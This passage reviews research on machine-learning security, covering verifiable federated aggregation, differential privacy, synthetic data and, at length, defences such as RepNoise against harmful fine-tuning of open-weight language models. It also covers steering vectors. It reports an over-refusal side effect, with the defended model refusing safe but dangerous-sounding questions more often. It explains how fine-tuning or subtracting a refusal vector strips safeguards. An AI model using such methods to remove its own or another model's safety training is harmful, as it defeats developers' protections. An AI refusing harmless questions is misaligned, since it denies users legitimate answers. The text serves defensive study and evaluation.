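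Mbonu and colleagues also want participants to be able to check the servers' work. Each server announces its own total and the combined result, and participants reject the round if the totals don't add up to that result. This would catch a server that announced 11 as the sum of 8 and 2, but not server A if it falsely claimed from the start that its total was 18, because 18 and 2 add up to the announced 20.

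*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), another paper Maple co-authored, describes a stronger check. For each number x in its update, a participant publishes a commitment gˣ, where g is a public value. Working back from gˣ to x is meant to be infeasible, but multiplying gˣ by gʸ gives gˣ⁺ʸ, a commitment to x + y. An honest server can therefore check another server's calculation against the commitments and refuse to help decrypt a false result. Kasyap and colleagues assume only that at least one server is honest. The others may collude with each other and with malicious participants.

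PRoVEFL also allows established filters such as the trimmed mean. The servers jointly create a secret multiplier r that none of them knows, and decrypt only scaled differences such as r × (x − y). The sign shows which of two updates is larger, which is all that sorting requires. A participant who colludes with a server could find r by dividing a scaled value by its own update, so the protocol adds random noise to the scaled values. But the noise has to be small enough to keep the updates in order, so it may hide the exact r but still allow a close estimate, which would reveal roughly what the other participants sent.

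In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy started at around 90% and fell only slightly with 40% attackers. One of the two attacks was designed to defeat trimmed means, which made this a harder test than the fixed attacks on the earlier schemes. When the filter was a simple limit on update size, each participant needed less than a second of computing and sent 10–20 MB. Krum, a filter that compares every pair of updates, required 26 GB of traffic for 200 participants, although the model had only 100,000 weights.

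### What finished models and datasets reveal

Hiding the updates does not stop the finished model from leaking information about its training data. Membership inference uses a model's higher confidence on its training examples to tell whether a particular record was among them. If a fraud detector classifies one payment with 99% confidence but similar ones with only about 80%, that payment was probably in its training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained on the patients of an HIV clinic, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

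Differential privacy limits what any such attack can achieve. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In other words, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise.

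The protection depends heavily on ε. If an attacker wrongly identifies 1% of the people who were not in the data as members, then with ε = 1 and δ close to zero, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those who were. With ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%, which provides almost no protection. Real attacks may fall well short of these limits, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

An organisation can also try to avoid the problem by releasing synthetic data, artificial records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. *Synthetic Data – what, why and how?* (2022), which Maple co-authored, argues that such data is not private by default. A program that learns its training data too well can reproduce it. *FLAIM* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2023) notes that generative adversarial networks, a common type of generator, often output exact copies of training records. Removing names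 wouldn't help much if the rest of a patient's record appeared unchanged.

FLAIM uses data that many parties hold separately to produce synthetic tables with a differential privacy guarantee. It builds on AIM, a method for data held in one place. AIM looks for a table of counts, such as people by age and employment status, that its current synthetic data matches poorly. It adds noise to the real counts, adjusts its statistical model to fit the noisy counts, and repeats. In FLAIM, each party chooses tables using its own data. The server has access only to the combined counts and adds the noise to them.

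A simple version of this works badly when the parties' data differ. If 20% of all patients are over 65 and the synthetic data already reflects that, a hospital where 80% of patients are over 65 would still see a large error and choose to measure age again. This would waste a measurement and pull the model towards the hospital's own unusual patients. FLAIM therefore estimates how unusual each party's data is by comparing its single-column counts with noisy counts for everyone, and subtracts that estimate from the apparent error before the party chooses what to measure.

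Maddock and colleagues tested this on seven datasets, each split among 100 parties, with about 10% taking part in each of ten rounds and ε set to 1. On Adult, a standard set of census records, FLAIM's average error in the counts was 0.43, compared with 0.80 for the simple version and 0.20 for AIM, which had all the data in one place. On Covtype, a forestry dataset, the errors were 0.17 for FLAIM and 0.06 for AIM. Much of the gap between FLAIM and AIM comes from so few parties taking part in each round.

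The main alternative was DistAIM, in which servers run AIM jointly on secret shares. FLAIM's error was no higher than DistAIM's on six of the seven datasets and within 0.01 of it on the other. When Maddock and colleagues let each method use its best number of rounds on the Adult dataset, DistAIM had half FLAIM's error, but each party sent and received 1,300 times as much data. FLAIM works best with 30 rounds or fewer because more rounds mean more noise.

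FLAIM's privacy guarantee covers one row of a table. If a bank customer has 20 payments in the data, each in its own row, the factor e^ε can grow to e^(20ε) for that customer. The parties also have to trust the server to add the noise. FLAIM guarantees only privacy, so a malicious party could still poison the synthetic data by submitting false counts.

A formal guarantee may not be enough to get the data released, either. *The Data Sharing Paradox of Synthetic Data in Healthcare* (2025), also co-authored by Maple, describes how synthetic health data often isn't shared, even though it was made for sharing. Researchers' privacy measures don't match what the rules on health data require, so the risk of identifying a patient remains unclear. A hospital has to decide whether anyone could recognise a particular patient, and neither a value of ε nor an average distance between real and synthetic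 records shows this directly. The average can look safe even if the generator has almost copied the record of the one patient with a rare disease.

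## Protecting released language models from harmful fine-tuning

After an evasion or poisoning attack, the developer usually still runs the model and can respond. But once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) on their own machines. The developer can't see or block this, or recall the model.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but more training can undo the refusals. An attacker collects harmful questions with answers that comply, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tested this on the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Their larger attacks took 26 minutes on average, on hardware that rents for about C$1.40 an hour. Earlier studies they cite suggest that refusals are easy to undo because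 refusal training depends on a small share of the weights and bypasses the model's harmful knowledge without removing it. Closed models face a similar threat if someone steals the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

### Four conditions for a defence

Rosati and a slightly different team, without Maple, had already set out four conditions that a defence should meet. The first is resistance. Let g be a measure of how harmful the model is and φ the highest level the developer will accept. The developer looks for weights θ that give

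max over θ of min { t : g(θ after t training steps) > φ }

The defence should make even the quickest successful attack take as many training steps as possible. It works if the attack requires more training than the attacker can carry out, even if the attack remains possible in principle.

Stability means that the defended model stays about as good at ordinary tasks as the original. Generalization means that the defence holds when the attacker trains on harmful examples that the developer never used. Trainability means that other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. A developer could easily get resistance by releasing a model that breaks under any further training, but developers publish weights largely so that others can adapt the model.

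### Turning harmful representations into noise

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, of which this version of Llama 2 has 32. Each layer produces a new list of numbers, called the text's representation at that layer. The model converts the last representation into a probability for each possible next word.

Suppose a tiny model represents a harmful question by one number, r = 3, and gives the harmful answer a score of w × r, where w is a weight in the last layer. With w = 1, the score is 3, which gives the answer a probability of 95%. Refusal training changes w to −1, which lowers the score to −3 and the probability to 5%. The model now looks safe, but r is still 3. When an attacker trains the model to give the harmful answer, the gradient for w is the error times r, or −0.95 × 3 = −2.86. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves w to 0.43 and raises the probability to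 78%.

Now suppose a defence has scattered the representations, so that one harmful question has r = 3 and another has r = −3. No value of w can make both harmful answers more likely than not, so the attacker has to retrain the earlier layers that produce r, which should take longer.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, is a defence of this kind. Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University is the lead author and Maple is one of nine co-authors. Before release, the developer trains the model to minimise

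ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

where α and β set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term, ℓ_stability, is the ordinary prediction error on harmless text. In the main experiment this text consisted of safe answers to 10,000 harmful questions, mostly refusals. Keeping the error low preserves the model's general abilities and its refusals.

The third term, ℓ_ascent, is the prediction error on harmful answers to the same questions. Because of the minus sign, training increases this error and makes the harmful answers less likely. Rosati and colleagues apply the term at every layer by converting each layer's representation directly into word probabilities.

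Lowering the probability of harmful text may, on its own, though, change only w in the tiny model. The noise term is meant to change r. It measures how far the representations of harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, random numbers that follow a bell curve. The measure, maximum mean discrepancy, takes a set of representations and a set of random points, and compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between them. It is close to zero when the two sets look alike. The second and third terms leave out the question because the model has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

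The theory behind this uses mutual information, I(X; Z), which measures how much a representation Z reveals about the input X. An output Y that the model computes from Z can't reveal more about the input than Z does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

If Z were pure noise, the right-hand side would be zero and the model couldn't produce an answer that fitted the question. Rosati and colleagues also use an approximation that drops several terms to argue that weights with a low I(X; Z) are a bad starting point for harmful training. But the attacker's training changes the layers that produce Z, so only experiments can show how long the protection lasts.

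In their experiments, the defence needed both terms. Without the noise term, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 reached 0.71 after the strongest of three attacks. Without the ascent term, it reached 0.74 to 0.77, slightly worse than with no defence. The paper is inconsistent about how the two terms were weighted. The main results use α = 1 and β = 0.001, which in the formula above puts nearly all the weight on noise. The paper's step-by-step algorithm swaps α and β, which would put nearly all the weight on ascent.

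### Tests on Llama 2

Rosati and colleagues attacked the model with questions and answers from BeaverTails, a dataset that covers 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime and animal abuse. They varied the strength of the attack in six steps. A classifier trained on about 330,000 labelled question-answer pairs then scored the model's answers to new harmful questions.

| Defence | Harmfulness before attack | Harmfulness after six attacks |
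|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47–0.74 |
| Extra refusal training | 0.05 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.05 | 0.26–0.77 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07–0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 |

Extra refusal training gave no protection. Security Vectors, an earlier method, resisted the weaker attacks, but it assumes that the defender controls the fine-tuning, which isn't true of a published model. Only RepNoise resisted all six attacks. In a separate test, the attacker trained the model to continue toxic text, and toxicity reached 0.74 without RepNoise and 0.07 with it.

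These figures are a best case, because the defence trained on the same examples as the attack. This overlap mattered little as long as both sets of examples came from BeaverTails. When the defence used one half of the data and the attack used the other, harmfulness stayed at 0.12 or below. The researchers also withheld five categories of harm from the defence, including crime and violence, and attacked with those. The defended model scored at most 0.14, while the undefended one scored between 0.40 and 0.81.

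The defended model lost very little on standard benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and the largest drop on any of the seven benchmarks was 0.02. But the defense also made the model less likely to fully answer safe questions that merely sound dangerous, such as what a bomb is, a side effect these benchmarks did not detect. On a set of such questions, the original model gave a full answer 88% of the time and the defended model only 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, in which the model answers but adds an objection.

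The defended model matched the original when the researchers fine-tuned both on five harmless tasks that involve turning ordinary text into structured data, such as extracting a video game's title, year and platforms from a description. After one of these tasks, however, an attack brought the defended model to 0.27, compared with 0.08 before the task, so a harmless user could weaken the defence without meaning to.

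The paper also reports low harmfulness scores on five other models, but scores near zero often meant that the attack had left the model unable to write coherently. One model, asked about stealing corn from the roadside, clearly refused before the attack and wrote nonsense about corn after it. This does stop the attacker, but it is not the same result as a model that keeps refusing after further training.

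Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's protection to its depth, meaning that it changes the representations in all the layers, not just the last few. To test this, they froze some layers while applying the defence, so that those layers kept their original weights. With roughly the first ten layers frozen, three attacks brought harmfulness to 0.72 or 0.73, about the same as with no defence. With the last dozen frozen, harmfulness stayed at 0.13 or below. This is good evidence that the early layers matter. However, freezing only the last layer let one of the three attacks reach 0.67, which fits their explanation less well.

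The evidence that RepNoise removes harmful information is weaker. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's representations to predict whether a text is harmful. If the information were gone, the probe should do badly. Its accuracy did fall significantly in a version of the defence with a much larger β, but in the version behind the main results it fell by only 0.003 on average, which could be chance. This result doesn't support the explanation, though it doesn't rule it out either, because a model may be able to recognise harmful text without being able to write it.

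### Where the defence fails

Stronger attacks succeed, including one in the paper that brought harmfulness to 0.74. The defence is also sensitive to training choices. When it was trained for two passes over the data instead of one, an attack could bring the model's harmfulness to 0.78. The random seed, which is the number that fixes the random choices made during training, matters too. Of the three seeds the researchers tried, two produced models that failed against at least one of the six attacks. A developer would therefore have to try many versions and attack each one before release.

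Changing the dataset can also break the defence. Rosati and colleagues defended a model with BeaverTails and attacked it with HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions. Harmfulness reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 when the same kind of attack used BeaverTails. Adding other HEX-PHI examples to the defence lowered the score to 0.01. The developer therefore needs examples from the attacker's domain, which the attacker chooses after the developer has finished. A defence built from harmful questions did not help against training on toxic text. After the weakest attack of this kind, the defended model was more toxic than the undefended one, at 0.63 compared with 0.40.

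### What later evaluations found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the released RepNoise model. The original tests had no randomness, so Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with ordinary random variation. The original results fell within the range they found, but some runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The worst runs matter more than the average because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A second implementation of the attack broke the defence more consistently.

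Qi and colleagues found similar problems in a second defence, TAR, which is meant to remove knowledge about weapons. One version of it often produced nonsense in reply to basic biology questions such as "What is microbiology?". They want developers to state exactly what a defence can withstand, as the makers of safes do, but they don't conclude that such defences are useless. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

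Researchers have proposed many more defences since then. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorted them by strategy. Anchoring defences, including RepNoise, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model. In both cases the developer prepares for a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

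They tested six of the defences on four models by continuing an attack for longer. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. The count slightly understates the defences, since the smallest increase was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 under the strongest attack, though, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

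A few runs went better for the defender. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout, although the defended model was much less capable to begin with (0.425 on a set of general tests, compared with 0.664). On another model, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness but cut capability from 0.455 to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a much less useful model. Zloczower and colleagues did not test RepNoise or any other defence that works mainly by removing harmful information, so the evidence against RepNoise still comes from the tests in the RepNoise paper and those of Qi and colleagues.

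Other work also suggests that defences protect against only a narrow range of attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks and defences before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another, and the results depended on the model. Testing methods are improving. *TamperTest*, a framework published in 2026, tracks a model's behaviour throughout an attack, while most earlier tests looked only at the start and the end.

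It is unclear how this carries over to the largest models. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that one long fine-tuning attack in published research cost about $200, but on a fairly small model. Its author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of breaking a safeguard grows with model size. If larger models take the same number of training steps to attack, the attack costs more because each step does. If they take fewer steps, that advantage may disappear.

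*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, points out that someone who runs a model themselves can also attack it without changing its weights, by manipulating its prompts or internal representations, and that this takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Reading and editing representations

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research field of manipulating models' internal representations, which has defensive uses. Maple is the last of the paper's nine authors, and the lead author, Lukasz Bartoszcze, also worked on RepNoise. The survey divides the field into reading, which finds the part of a representation that corresponds to a concept such as honesty or harmfulness, and control, which changes it.

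A common method compares pairs of prompts. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and a researcher wants to find what corresponds to refusal. In the first pair, the model refuses one prompt, with representation (3, 2), and answers the other, with (1, 2). In the second pair the representations are (4, 1) and (0, 1). The differences are (2, 0) and (4, 0), and their average is the steering vector v = (3, 0). Reading means checking how far a new representation points in the direction of v. Control means adding a multiple of v while the model is running:

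R′ = R + αv

Here α sets the strength of the change and is unrelated to the α in RepNoise. Suppose a harmful request produces (0, 2) and the model is about to answer it. Adding v once gives (3, 2), and the model refuses.

A monitor could read a model's representations to catch harmful requests that look innocent as text. Conditional activation steering adds the refusal vector only when the representation resembles a chosen type of request, so that other answers stay the same. Circuit breakers train the model so that harmful representations lead away from a harmful answer. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that circuit breakers cut harmful outputs by more than 90% under a range of attacks, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Elsewhere, however, they say that steering can reduce performance on a test of conversation by as much as 15–20%, and they cite the circuit-breaker paper as one of two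 sources for that. Investigators can also trace stolen models by comparing two models' representations of the same inputs to judge whether one derives from the other, even after someone has fine-tuned it.

The survey describes several obstacles to steering. A steering vector may capture the wrong property. For example, if most of the true statements in a dataset are short and simple, a vector meant to capture truthfulness may only make the model write simple sentences. In some datasets, steering has the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half of the examples. A large α reliably changes the behaviour but can reduce the output to nonsense, while a small one may do nothing. Researchers mostly find the right strength and layer by trial and error, on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Many test with multiple-choice questions, and at least one method that worked on these failed when the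 model had to write freely.

Adding a vector makes sense only if the model stores a concept as a direction. Bartoszcze and colleagues find good evidence that some concepts are stored this way, but much less evidence that all of them are. Both the reading and the control methods could miss a harmful concept stored in a more complicated way. Early experiments also suggest that simple probes aren't enough to detect a model that is deceiving its users.

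For published models the most serious obstacle is dual use. The defender in the example added (3, 0) to get a refusal, but anyone who holds the weights can subtract it. In their survey, Bartoszcze and colleagues write that any beneficial intervention is just as easy to reverse. One method they cover can strengthen a model's safeguards, but in tests on Llama 2 it also cut refusals of harmful prompts from 20% to under 1%. They therefore call for ways to detect tampering and to build a beneficial representation into a model irreversibly. RepNoise was an attempt at something close to the second. The survey's short entry on it reports that it makes harmful behaviour significantly harder to recover, but doesn't mention the attacks that had already recovered it.
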